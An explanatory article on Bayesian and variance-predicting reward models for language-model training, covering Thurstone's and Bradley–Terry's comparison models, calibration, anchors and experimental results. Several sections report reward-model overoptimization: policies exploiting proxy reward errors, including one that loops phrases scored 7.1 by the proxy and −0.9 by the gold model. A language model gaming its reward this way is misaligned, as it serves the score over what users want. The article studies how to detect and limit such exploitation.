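# Uncertainty-aware reward models built from Bayesian pairwise preference learning

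## Reward models, their errors and the uses of an uncertainty estimate

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score representing how good people would find the response. Developers train it on pairwise comparisons, in which a person, or sometimes another AI system, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then use the scores either to train a language model further so that it produces high-scoring responses, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or to select the highest-scoring response from many that the language model generates.

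An ordinary reward model gives a response a score but no indication of how much evidence supports it. An uncertainty-aware reward model also gives a spread, which measures how uncertain the score is. Bayesian pairwise preference learning is one principled way to get that spread. It starts with a probability distribution over the rewards that responses might have, updates it on comparisons between pairs of responses, and takes both a best estimate and a spread from the resulting distribution, called the posterior. The statistics go back to work on psychological measurement that L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. They are of interest now because a search for high scores finds both good responses and bad ones that the reward model overrates.

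### From comparisons to scores

People can usually choose between two answers more easily than they can grade one on a fixed scale. To get from choices to scores, statisticians assume that each response has a latent reward, an unobserved quality that comparisons reveal with noise. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952, gives the noise a definite form:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

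Here σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A reward advantage of 1 raises that chance to 73 per cent, and an advantage of 3 raises it to 95 per cent. The predictions depend only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them. Replacing the logistic noise with normal noise gives Thurstone's model. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and it has remained in use mainly because it worked in the early systems.

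To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small linear layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into one number. Training then raises the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the choices people made. For each comparison the loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if they tie, and 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points lower. The size of the gradient with respect to the score difference equals the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, so confident mistakes change the weights most. Developers commonly make only one pass over the comparisons, because further passes tend to overfit them.

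### Two ways to optimize against the scores

In reinforcement learning, the language model under training (the policy) produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO adjusts the policy towards higher scores. Left alone, this can drag the policy far from ordinary language. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

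KL divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, averaged over responses from the new policy. It is measured here in nats. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) recall in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that the best policy under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales. Any error in the reward r is therefore exponentiated too. If the reward model overrates a response by 3, then at β = 1 the response becomes about 20 times more probable, relative to other responses, than its true quality warrants. At β = 0.5 the factor is about 400.

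Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights alone. It draws n responses, scores them all and keeps the top one. This too amounts to a new policy, and a standard formula gives its distance from the old one:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from each response's rank among all possible responses, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The rank u of a single draw is uniformly distributed, while the rank of the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winning draws gives log n − (n − 1)/n, so the distance grows slowly with n. For 1,000 draws it is 5.9 nats. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) used 12,500 draws per prompt, which gives about 8.4 nats.

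*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Even if best-of-n always returns the good output, it is only log 2 = 0.69 nats from the original model, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The gap between the formula and the true value is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response, so it is small when the draws are unlikely to include repeats. At n = 12,500, the gap is under a third of a nat if no response is more likely than one in a billion. Long free-form answers should often meet that condition, but yes-or-no answers never will.

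### The overoptimization experiment of 2022

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For reward models, the corresponding failure is called overoptimization. As training raises the policy's scores, the true quality of its responses rises at first, then falls while the scores keep rising. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy keeps scoring higher on new prompts as well as old, even though the scores no longer track what users want. Typical results are long, confident answers that help no more than short ones, or strings of rare tokens that happen to score well.

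Measuring the effect with human judges would take a very large number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a model. This "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, stood in for true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers held out a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using only the proxy's scores, and recorded how the gold score changed.

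The gold reward rose and then fell, and its path fitted two simple curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gains were

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient above. The first curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the policy is no better than it was before optimization. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more gently. It cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The curve predicted the new points well, which is evidence that the form holds beyond the data used to choose it.

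As the proxy's parameter count grew, β shrank smoothly, so the decline began later and was milder. More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size hardly beat chance. Making four passes over the same data brought no improvement, while one pass over four times as much data helped considerably. Larger policies gained less from optimization but peaked at nearly the same KL distance. The KL penalty, which practitioners had taken for a safeguard, acted like early stopping, since the gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL figures from the two methods are not directly comparable.

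Their explanation of the two constants bears directly on uncertainty. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normal. Selecting on the proxy then selects partly on noise, and the true gain equals the apparent gain multiplied by the ratio of the gold reward's variance to the combined variance of gold reward and noise. That ratio is positive, so this kind of noise slows the gain but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal, and most of β, to the search carrying the policy into responses unlike the training data, where what the proxy learned no longer holds. For example, a proxy trained only on comparisons that longer answers won will keep rewarding length after it stops being useful. An uncertainty estimate that rises on unfamiliar responses would therefore take effect where most of the damage occurs.

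Optimizing a policy against a proxy reward model can severely degrade its answers. In a reinforcement-learning run by Yang and colleagues, when asked for an example of a company that gives back to its community, the policy repeated phrases about integrity and quality in a loop. The proxy scored this text at 7.1, while the gold reward model scored it at −0.9.

The synthetic design, like every later experiment with a gold reward model, measures the gap between the proxy and the labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues' proxies also had the same architecture as the gold model, so they may have shared errors with it that human judges would have exposed.

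### What later work has changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train the policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging quality. The curve also fitted well here, with half the error of a quadratic in KL, though a quadratic in the square root of KL did about as well. The exact functional form may matter less than the fact that quality rises and then falls.

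The largest gap in the 2022 results was the lack of a clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supply one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K, the KL budget, and log M, where M is the number of comparisons. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward, against 80.3 per cent for the square root of M and 57.1 per cent for M itself. Log M did nearly as well as its square root, at 99.0 per cent, and slightly better when a third of the labels were wrong. The evidence for slow, logarithmic returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for the square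 root. Increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the square root of log M by only 40 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues located each peak using the gold reward. A developer doesn't have the gold reward and must use the comparisons alone to decide how far to optimize. An uncertainty estimate might help by indicating when the reward model's scores are no longer reliable. KL divergence is a poor substitute, and *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* gives a theoretical reason. How much true value survives optimization depends on the tails of the reward error, meaning how often the reward model is wildly wrong, and KL divergence doesn't measure that.

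Since 2022, much training has also moved to rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematics answer is correct or code passes its tests. Where answers cannot be verified, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback remains the predominant method, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). The reward then comes from a reward model or from a language model acting as judge. The problem persists with language-model judges. In the paper's controlled experiments, policies trained against ordinary language-model judges earned increasingly high rewards from the judge used in training, but their rewards from a stronger reference judge eventually fell.

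### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a hundred people choose between two names for a new café, and 52 prefer the first. Asking ten thousand people would give a more precise estimate of the proportion, but the next person's choice would be just as hard to predict. This remaining unpredictability is called aleatoric uncertainty. It comes from variation in the judgments themselves, so more data can't remove it.

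Suppose a reward model trained on everyday English conversation has to compare two answers about Maltese tenancy law, one right and one wrong. Maltese lawyers would immediately agree on which is right, but the model has seen no such comparisons, so the difference between its scores depends on how it happens to extrapolate. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data, and a few hundred comparisons on the subject would reduce it.

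An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model might return 0.52 in both cases, or 0.95 for the wrong legal answer. Its probability accounts for disagreement among people but not for the model's uncertainty about the reward. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, therefore defines an uncertainty-aware reward model as one that can put bounds around the reward itself.

Bayesian updating can reverse the ranking of two responses when their scores differ in epistemic uncertainty. Suppose true rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and two responses have raw scores of 2 and 4. The first resembles much of the training data, so its score has an error variance of 0.25. The second is unfamiliar, and its score has an error variance of 4. Multiplying each score by the fraction given earlier, true variance over total variance, gives best estimates of 2 ×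 0.8 = 1.6 and 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so the unfamiliar response now ranks below the familiar one.

A step in the proof by Aouad and colleagues uses the posterior mean, the average reward given all the comparisons, as the proxy. For any policy that uses only those comparisons, expected gold reward then equals expected proxy reward, so raising one raises the other, and on average there is no overoptimization. This result requires the right prior and an exact posterior, and nobody has either for a language model with billions of weights. Experiments are needed to show how much of the protection remains under approximation. A learned reward model will always contain some error, but the decline in gold reward during overoptimization comes from error that the model fails to discount. Lambert's claim that overoptimization is unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is a learned model is therefore, strictly,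 too strong.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies: of all the comparisons in which it gives the favoured response an 80 per cent chance, that response wins about 80 per cent. The commonest summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts the predictions into bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average predicted probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to the number of predictions in each bin. Here is an invented reward model on 1,000 comparisons:

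| Predicted chance that the favoured response wins | Comparisons | Average prediction | Observed frequency | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 150 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.0015 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 150 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.0045 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.0120 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.0220 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 300 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.0420 |

The last column adds up to an expected calibration error of 0.082. The model is overconfident, especially in its most confident predictions, which are also the ones an optimizer tends to exploit. Hard labels can cause this pattern. Hahami and colleagues point out that the usual training data records the same kind of win whether people split 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. The harm is greatest when the dataset records only the majority's choice. If each label is instead the choice of one randomly selected person,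 the labels for near-ties split almost evenly over many pairs, and the model can learn from that. Gao and colleagues had this problem with their synthetic labels, which always favoured the higher gold score, and rescaled their proxies afterwards to correct for it.

A low calibration error doesn't show that a model can tell safe predictions from doubtful ones. The invented model picks the winner in 706 of the 1,000 comparisons, and a model that made the same picks but gave every one a probability of 0.706 would have an error of zero. The error is also measured only on the test set. A model can be well calibrated on ordinary pairs and badly wrong about the single response that a search selects from 12,500.

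### What the estimate is for

Researchers have put reward uncertainty to three uses, and each asks something different of the estimate.

One use of an uncertainty estimate is to lower suspect rewards during optimization. The developer subtracts a penalty that grows with the uncertainty, so a response needs both a high score and low uncertainty to win. For this to help, the uncertainty must be large on the responses that the reward model overrates. If it is large everywhere, or large on novel responses, good and bad alike, the penalty mostly restrains the policy.

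Another use is to flag unfamiliar inputs and pass them to a better judge, such as a person or a stronger and more expensive language model. For this, the uncertainty estimates need to rank the comparisons correctly, but their size matters little. The reward model's mistakes should be concentrated among the comparisons it marks as most uncertain, so that a limited number of referrals catches many of them.

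The remaining use is active learning, which means choosing which comparisons to ask people to judge, before any optimization. Human judgments are expensive, and a model learns little from a comparison whose outcome it can already predict. Active learning depends more than the other uses on separating the two kinds of uncertainty. The Maltese tenancy question is worth an annotator's time because the model lacks data on it, but a rule that selected comparisons only because their predictions were near 0.5 would also keep choosing pairs of café names, where people's tastes differ and more labels would teach the model little.

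## Thurstone's law of comparative judgment and reward models that predict a variance

The Bradley–Terry model gives every response the same amount of noise. L. L. Thurstone's model, which is 25 years older, allows the noise to differ between items, and several recent reward models use this idea to predict both a mean reward and a variance for each response. The variance comes from one extra output, called a variance head, so it takes less computation than almost any other uncertainty estimate. However, it measures how much people's judgments of a response vary, and people can agree closely on a subject the reward model has learned nothing about.

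### The law of 1927

When Thurstone wrote *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, psychologists wanted scales for qualities that have no physical measure, such as the excellence of handwriting. He started from the fact that a person who compares the same two specimens many times does not always choose the same one. He called the observer's reaction to a specimen on a given occasion the discriminal process. The reaction varies from one occasion to the next. Its most common value is the specimen's scale value, which corresponds to the latent reward r, and its standard deviation is the specimen's discriminal dispersion, s. A specimen that looks excellent on some occasions and mediocre on others has a large dispersion.

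Thurstone defined the scale as the spacing that makes reactions normally distributed, rather than claiming that they are so on a scale that already exists. The definition can still fail a test, because the spacing that makes the reactions to one specimen normal must also do so for its neighbours, and it may not.

The law itself, solved for the preference probability, is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)² − 2ρ·s(A)·s(B)) ).

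Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and ρ is the correlation between the two reactions within a single judgment. The observer prefers A when the reaction to A is higher. Because the two reactions are jointly normal, their difference is also normal, with mean r(A) − r(B) and the variance under the square root, so Φ gives the probability that this difference is positive.

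The correlation ρ can be positive because a judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, or negative because a very fine specimen makes the one beside it look worse. Shared moods cancel out of a comparison, so they make a given gap easier to see. With dispersions of 1 and a gap of 1, the law predicts that A wins 76 per cent of comparisons if ρ is zero, 84 per cent if it is 0.5 and 72 per cent if it is −0.5.

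### What the five cases assume

If every pair of items has its own correlation, each observed proportion adds another unknown, so the scale values can't be determined no matter how many comparisons are made. Thurstone therefore described five cases, which give up some realism to make the equations solvable.

| Case | Judges | Assumptions | Unknowns for n items | Fewest items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
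| I | One person, judging each pair many times | The same correlation for all pairs | 2n − 1 | 5 |
| II | Many people, each judging each pair once | As in Case I, with perceived quality normal across the group | 2n − 1 | 5 |
| III | Either | Zero correlation | 2n − 2 | 4 |
| IV | Either | Zero correlation, dispersions fairly similar | 2n − 2 | 4 |
| V | Either | Zero correlation, equal dispersions | n − 1 | 2 |

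Comparing n items in all possible pairs yields n(n − 1)/2 proportions. One item's scale value serves as the zero point and its dispersion as the unit of measurement, so neither counts as an unknown. In Case I, five items then give ten proportions for nine unknowns, while four items give only six proportions for seven unknowns.

Case IV simplifies Case III for hand calculation by replacing the square root with 0.707 times the sum of the two dispersions, which makes the equations linear. For dispersions of 1 and 1.5, this approximation is only 2 per cent too low. Thurstone expected Case IV to be the most useful version in future work, and recommended Case V for "rather coarse scaling".

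The assumption behind Case II matters most for reward models, whose comparisons come from many annotators. Thurstone considered it safe unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features, but annotators often are split this way. If half of them want short answers and the other half want thorough ones, the perceived quality of a long answer has two peaks, and a single normal curve is centred where few judgments lie. To address this, *PRISM*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, uses a mixture of normal curves, whose separate components can represent conflicting preferences.

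In Case V, the quality gap between two items is 1.414·x, in units of their common dispersion, where x is the normal quantile of the observed proportion. For a 76 per cent preference, x is 0.706, so the items lie almost exactly one dispersion apart. If the gap stays at 1 but the second item's dispersion rises to 2, the denominator in the law rises from √2 to √5, and the predicted preference falls to Φ(0.447), or 67 per cent. Applying Case V to that 67 per cent would give a gap of 0.63, although the true gap is still 1.

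Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, used examples like these to criticize the educational scales of his time, whose makers treated equal win rates as equal differences in quality. Suppose specimen B's dispersion is 1.5 times A's, and C's is 1.5 times B's. B lies above A by A's dispersion, and C lies above B by B's dispersion. B then beats A in 71 per cent of comparisons, and C beats B in 71 per cent, although the second gap is 1.5 times the first. In another example, B and C have the same scale value, but judges agree closely about B and disagree widely about C. B might beat A 90 or 95 per cent of the time, and C only 70 or 80 per cent. Thurstone thought equal dispersions were plausible for lifted weights, which look alike, but not for English compositions, which are much closer to chatbot responses.

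### Normal and logistic noise

The Bradley–Terry model is Case V with a different noise distribution. It adds independent noise from a standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, to each item's reward. The difference between two such noise terms follows the logistic distribution, so the probability that A is preferred to B is σ(r(A) − r(B)). Because the noise has the same distribution for every item, the model cannot represent judges disagreeing more about one item's reward than another's.

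Choosing between the normal and the logistic curve matters less than that restriction. One way to compare the curves is to stretch the logistic curve so that both give the same prediction at a gap of one dispersion, which corresponds to 1.15 points of Bradley–Terry reward.

| Gap in dispersions | Normal noise | Logistic noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 97.0% |
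| 4 | 99.8% | 99.0% |

The normal and logistic curves nearly coincide where most human comparisons fall and separate in the tails. At a gap of four dispersions, the weaker item wins about once in 430 comparisons under normal noise and once in 100 under logistic noise. A wrong label at that gap therefore produces a gradient about twice as large in the normal model as in the logistic model. The normal model's gradient keeps growing as the gap widens, while the logistic model's levels off, so the heavier tails of Bradley–Terry help when annotators sometimes click the wrong button.

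### Reward models with a dispersion for every response

Thurstone estimated a scale value and a dispersion for each specimen. A reward model has to predict them for responses that nobody has compared, so it computes both from the text. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, describe the standard design. A language model turns the prompt and response into a vector, one linear layer maps the vector to the mean reward, and another maps it to the variance, with a function at the end that keeps the variance positive. The probability of preferring A to B is then

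Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) ),

which is Case III. They call this a Gaussian reward model.

Datasets that record several votes for each pair show why a predicted variance is useful. If three of five annotators prefer a response, a Bradley–Terry model can fit the 60 per cent only with a reward gap of about 0.4. It fits the same gap whether the two responses are nearly identical or differ greatly and divide the annotators. A Gaussian model can represent the second case with a larger gap and larger variances. Fang and colleagues confirmed the effect on Bradley–Terry models, which produced smaller gaps when trained on the vote shares than when trained on the majority's choice.

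Sun and colleagues proposed the Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM) in 2025. It belongs to the same family but is closer to Bradley–Terry. It gives each response a normal distribution of rewards and predicts the preference by averaging the logistic function of the reward difference over both distributions. They designed it to allow longer reinforcement-learning runs, because they judged that earlier uncertainty-aware reward models did too little to stop policies from exploiting reward errors.

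### Why comparisons alone do not fix both quantities

A gap of 1 between two items with dispersions 1 and 1 predicts a 76 per cent preference, because 1/√2 = 0.707. A gap of 1.58 with dispersions 1 and 2 predicts the same preference, because 1.58/√5 = 0.707. Ten million comparisons of the two items would estimate the 76 per cent very precisely but would not show which gap and dispersions are correct.

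Fang and colleagues prove the general version. Adding a constant to all the means in a Gaussian reward model leaves its predictions unchanged, as in Bradley–Terry. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number also leaves them unchanged. Bradley–Terry doesn't allow this rescaling because the scale of its noise is fixed.

Reward-model data leave more freedom than this, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses a Bradley–Terry model whose noise varies from prompt to prompt, and finds that yes-or-no preferences identify only the ratio of the reward gap to the noise. Both can therefore be multiplied by a different factor for each prompt without changing the predictions. The same is true of a Gaussian reward model, where doubling the means and standard deviations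 of all responses to a single prompt leaves every prediction intact. Thurstone needed at least four items and all six comparisons among them to solve for unequal dispersions, whereas many preference datasets have two responses per prompt and therefore one proportion for two unknowns. A neural network can't rescale each prompt freely because it shares weights across prompts, but then its architecture determines the scale rather than the comparisons.

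PURM's logistic function has a fixed unit, but this only weakly constrains the scale of the rewards. A reward gap of 1 with no variance gives a predicted preference of 73 per cent, and so does a gap of 2 when each reward has a standard deviation of 1.95. In general, increasing all the gaps by some factor and enlarging the variances to match leaves the predictions almost the same.

How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the variance. If best-of-n sampling ranks responses by the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, doubling every mean and standard deviation for a prompt doubles the scores and leaves the winner unchanged. A fixed threshold, such as discarding any response with a standard deviation above 3, is affected by the doubling and can treat two prompts quite differently for no reason in the data. An error in the relative standard deviations is worse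 because it can change the winner. In the 76 per cent pair, if the less preferred response has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, subtracting two standard deviations gives it a score of −2. If the preferred response also has a standard deviation of 1, its mean is 1, and it wins with a score of −1. If its standard deviation is 2, its mean is 1.58, and it loses with a score of −2.42.

Other kinds of data can identify parameters that pairwise comparisons cannot. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) considers the hardest version of Thurstone's law, in which dispersions are unequal and every pair has its own correlation. Pairwise comparisons cannot recover the means and covariances in this version, but asking people to choose the best of three options can. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to choose. In its model, evidence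 for one option accumulates until it reaches a boundary, so a strong preference tends to produce a quick choice. Choices alone determine only the product of preference strength and boundary height, but adding response times makes it possible to estimate each separately.

### Anchors

Fang and colleagues add absolute judgments. Besides the comparisons, each response in a second dataset has two labels, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. In effect each response is rated bad, middling or good. Write τ₁ and τ₂ for the thresholds, and z₁ and z₂ for the normal quantiles of the proportions of judgments that place the response above each. Then

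s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

With two thresholds, the proportions of judgments above each one determine both the position and the dispersion of every response separately. The less preferred item of the 76 per cent pair is at zero on the scale. If the thresholds are at −1 and 1, a dispersion of 1 would place 84 per cent of judgments above the lower threshold and 16 per cent above the upper one. With a dispersion of 2, the figures would be 69 and 31 per cent. These proportions can therefore be used to distinguish the two accounts that the comparisons could not separate. A single threshold would not be enough, because it would give one equation for two unknowns. The thresholds should be neither so close together that the labels become redundant nor so extreme that almost all responses fall on the same side.

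Training minimizes the usual loss on the comparisons plus 0.1 times a loss on the three-way ratings. A theorem bounds the error of both the mean and the variance, and the size of the smaller dataset limits how fast the error shrinks. In a simulation with known means and dispersions, the method recovered both, while a Gaussian model trained only on comparisons did not. The method still outperformed the Gaussian model when Fang and colleagues corrupted up to 40 per cent of the anchor labels.

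The theory requires each label to be a fresh draw from the varying human judgments of a response, but the experiments on real text use labels generated by models. Existing preference datasets rarely include ratings of single responses, so Fang and colleagues scored the responses with either a strong public reward model from Skywork or the language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. A reward model gives a response the same score every time, and the language models ran at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness. The labels therefore carry no direct information about how much people disagree, and the variance head can learn from them only how hard it is to predict which band a response falls into.

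Training used four datasets with several votes per pair. The votes came from people in MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and from ten reward models in PersonalLLM. The main test was RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The table shows accuracy for models of 3 and 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3 family.

| Reward model | MultiPref, 3B | HelpSteer3, 3B | MultiPref, 8B | HelpSteer2, 8B |
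|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 87.1% |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 77.7% | 69.0% | 85.1% |
| Gaussian, no anchors | 73.2% | 78.7% | 78.3% | 88.2% |
| Anchors from Skywork | 82.1% | 82.7% | 82.9% | 88.0% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.4% | 79.9% | 80.7% | 88.8% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 83.8% | 83.1% | 87.6% |

Without anchors, the variance head improved some results and worsened others, and the predicted means and variances were strongly correlated. Anchors weakened that correlation. With anchors, accuracy on RewardBench usually rose, by as much as 10 points. The gains were smaller on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. Among the 3-billion-parameter models trained on MultiPref, ordinary Bradley–Terry did better on PPE-P than the anchored models, scoring 59.3 per cent against 56.3 per cent with Skywork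 anchors and 58.2 per cent with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The gains may come partly from better identification and partly from the anchors, which pass on some of a better judge's knowledge. The Skywork model that supplied anchors scores 93.1 per cent on RewardBench by itself, far above any model trained with its labels, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 86.1 per cent. A Bradley–Terry model might have benefited from the same labels. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores only 81.7 per cent, and three of the four models in the table trained with its anchors scored higher, so copying the judge can't explain all of their accuracy. Testing a Bradley–Terry model with access to the anchor labels would separate the two explanations, but the experiments don't include one.

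Fang and colleagues also optimized against these reward models, with a 1-billion-parameter policy and a 13-billion-parameter reward model, UltraRM, as the gold reward. In best-of-n sampling with up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts, the anchored models selected responses with higher gold scores than the baselines did. Ranking by a low quantile of the predicted reward distribution, which favours responses with small variances, improved the selection further. This is mild optimization, since 64 draws correspond to at most 3.2 nats of KL divergence, compared with about 10 in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Under reinforcement learning with PPO, the anchored models remained stable, but the Bradley–Terry model with majority labels deteriorated quickly, and so did the Gaussian model without anchors, despite its variance head.

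### Fitting the variance to ratings

A variance head can also avoid the scale problem by learning from ratings instead of comparisons. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) trains one on HelpSteer2's numerical scores for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The Uncertainty-aware Reward Model (URM) predicts a normal distribution for each attribute, with mean μ and standard deviation s. A weighted sum of the attribute scores gives the reward, and the sum of the variances gives the uncertainty. The rating scale has a zero point and a unit, so when the model predicts the same mean but different variances for two responses, the difference can be checked against the ratings.

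Lou and colleagues tried two losses. Maximum likelihood minimizes, for each rating R,

log s + (R − μ)² / (2s²).

The first term decreases as the spread shrinks, while the second becomes large if the spread is too small for the errors. The best value of s² is the average squared error, so if one kind of response receives ratings of 1 and 3 equally often, the model should predict a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The other loss is the squared distance between the rating and a random score drawn from the predicted distribution. Its average over the draws is (R − μ)² + s², so reducing s always lowers it, however much the raters disagree. In training, s shrank to about 0.01.

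Maximum likelihood, the method that gives the variance a clear meaning, was less accurate than the sampling loss. FsfairX, an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored 84.4 per cent on RewardBench. Further training raised this to 87.6 with maximum likelihood, 89.9 with the sampling loss and 88.3 in an otherwise identical model without a variance head, so most of the improvement came from the additional training data. A stronger Skywork model started at 92.5 and reached 92.9 with the sampling loss, but fell to 92.0 without a variance head and 91.7 with maximum likelihood. The 92.9 slightly exceeded the 92.0 of Nemotron, a reward model with 340 billion parameters, but it benefited a little from an extra layer trained on data that overlapped with the benchmark. Without that layer, the four category scores average 92.6. A gain of a few tenths of a point is little evidence that modelling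 a distribution improves accuracy, though Lou and colleagues suggest it might make training more robust by adding noise.

URME, the ensemble version of URM, consists of three URMs trained with different random seeds. It measures uncertainty in two ways, by the largest difference between the members' rewards and by the largest variance that any member predicts.

### Whether a variance head can warn about unfamiliar inputs

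Thurstone's 1927 paper separates the dispersion of each item from the error in estimating a proportion from a limited number of judgments, and weights each equation according to its standard error. Suppose that 76 out of 100 judgments favour one item in Case V. The estimated gap is 1.00, with a standard error of 0.19. With 10,000 judgments and the same proportion, the standard error falls to 0.02, but the dispersion of each item is still 1. The standard error is epistemic uncertainty, while the dispersion, which a variance head learns, is aleatoric. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) makes the same distinction. It treats URM's variance as a measure of ambiguity in human data, and says that models with a distribution over their weights capture the reward model's own uncertainty. The Gaussian-process approach also captures this uncertainty, but with a distribution over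 whole reward functions.

Even a perfect variance head would therefore miss some dangerous inputs. The lawyers agree on the Maltese tenancy question, so the true dispersion is small, and a perfect head would predict a small variance even if the predicted mean were badly wrong. A real head's prediction on such inputs could be large or small, because its loss covers only the training data and its output elsewhere depends on how the network extrapolates.

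Lou and colleagues used multiplication problems with random numbers as unfamiliar inputs, because such numbers were unlikely to appear in training data and language models are poor at arithmetic. URM predicted much larger variances on these problems than on familiar examples, and the members of URME disagreed more. This is limited evidence that the models can recognize unfamiliar inputs. The appendix lists three multiplication prompts, a very small sample of the ways an input can be unfamiliar. The familiar examples came from the training set, HelpSteer2, and were chosen for their consistent scores, so a variance head should predict low variance on them even if it cannot recognize new inputs. All three listed products are also correct, so a penalty on uncertainty would have lowered the reward for correct answers.

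In reply to the general objection, they grant that the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate, but argue that a prediction with high uncertainty of either kind is unreliable and that a developer can filter it out. This argument justifies acting on a high variance, but it doesn't help with the tenancy answers, because their variance may be low.

The other part concerns the sampling loss, which pushes the spread down on every training example. Lou and colleagues argue that the remaining spread therefore indicates the model's "confidence and familiarity" with the input rather than disagreement among people. The argument has some merit, because training would shrink the spread most on inputs like those it has seen and might leave it larger on inputs far from them. But the same weights produce the spread everywhere, so shrinking it on familiar inputs could also shrink it on unfamiliar ones.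 The reported experiments don't show how far this happens, because Lou and colleagues used the maximum-likelihood version for their studies of uncertainty, having found that it quantified uncertainty better.

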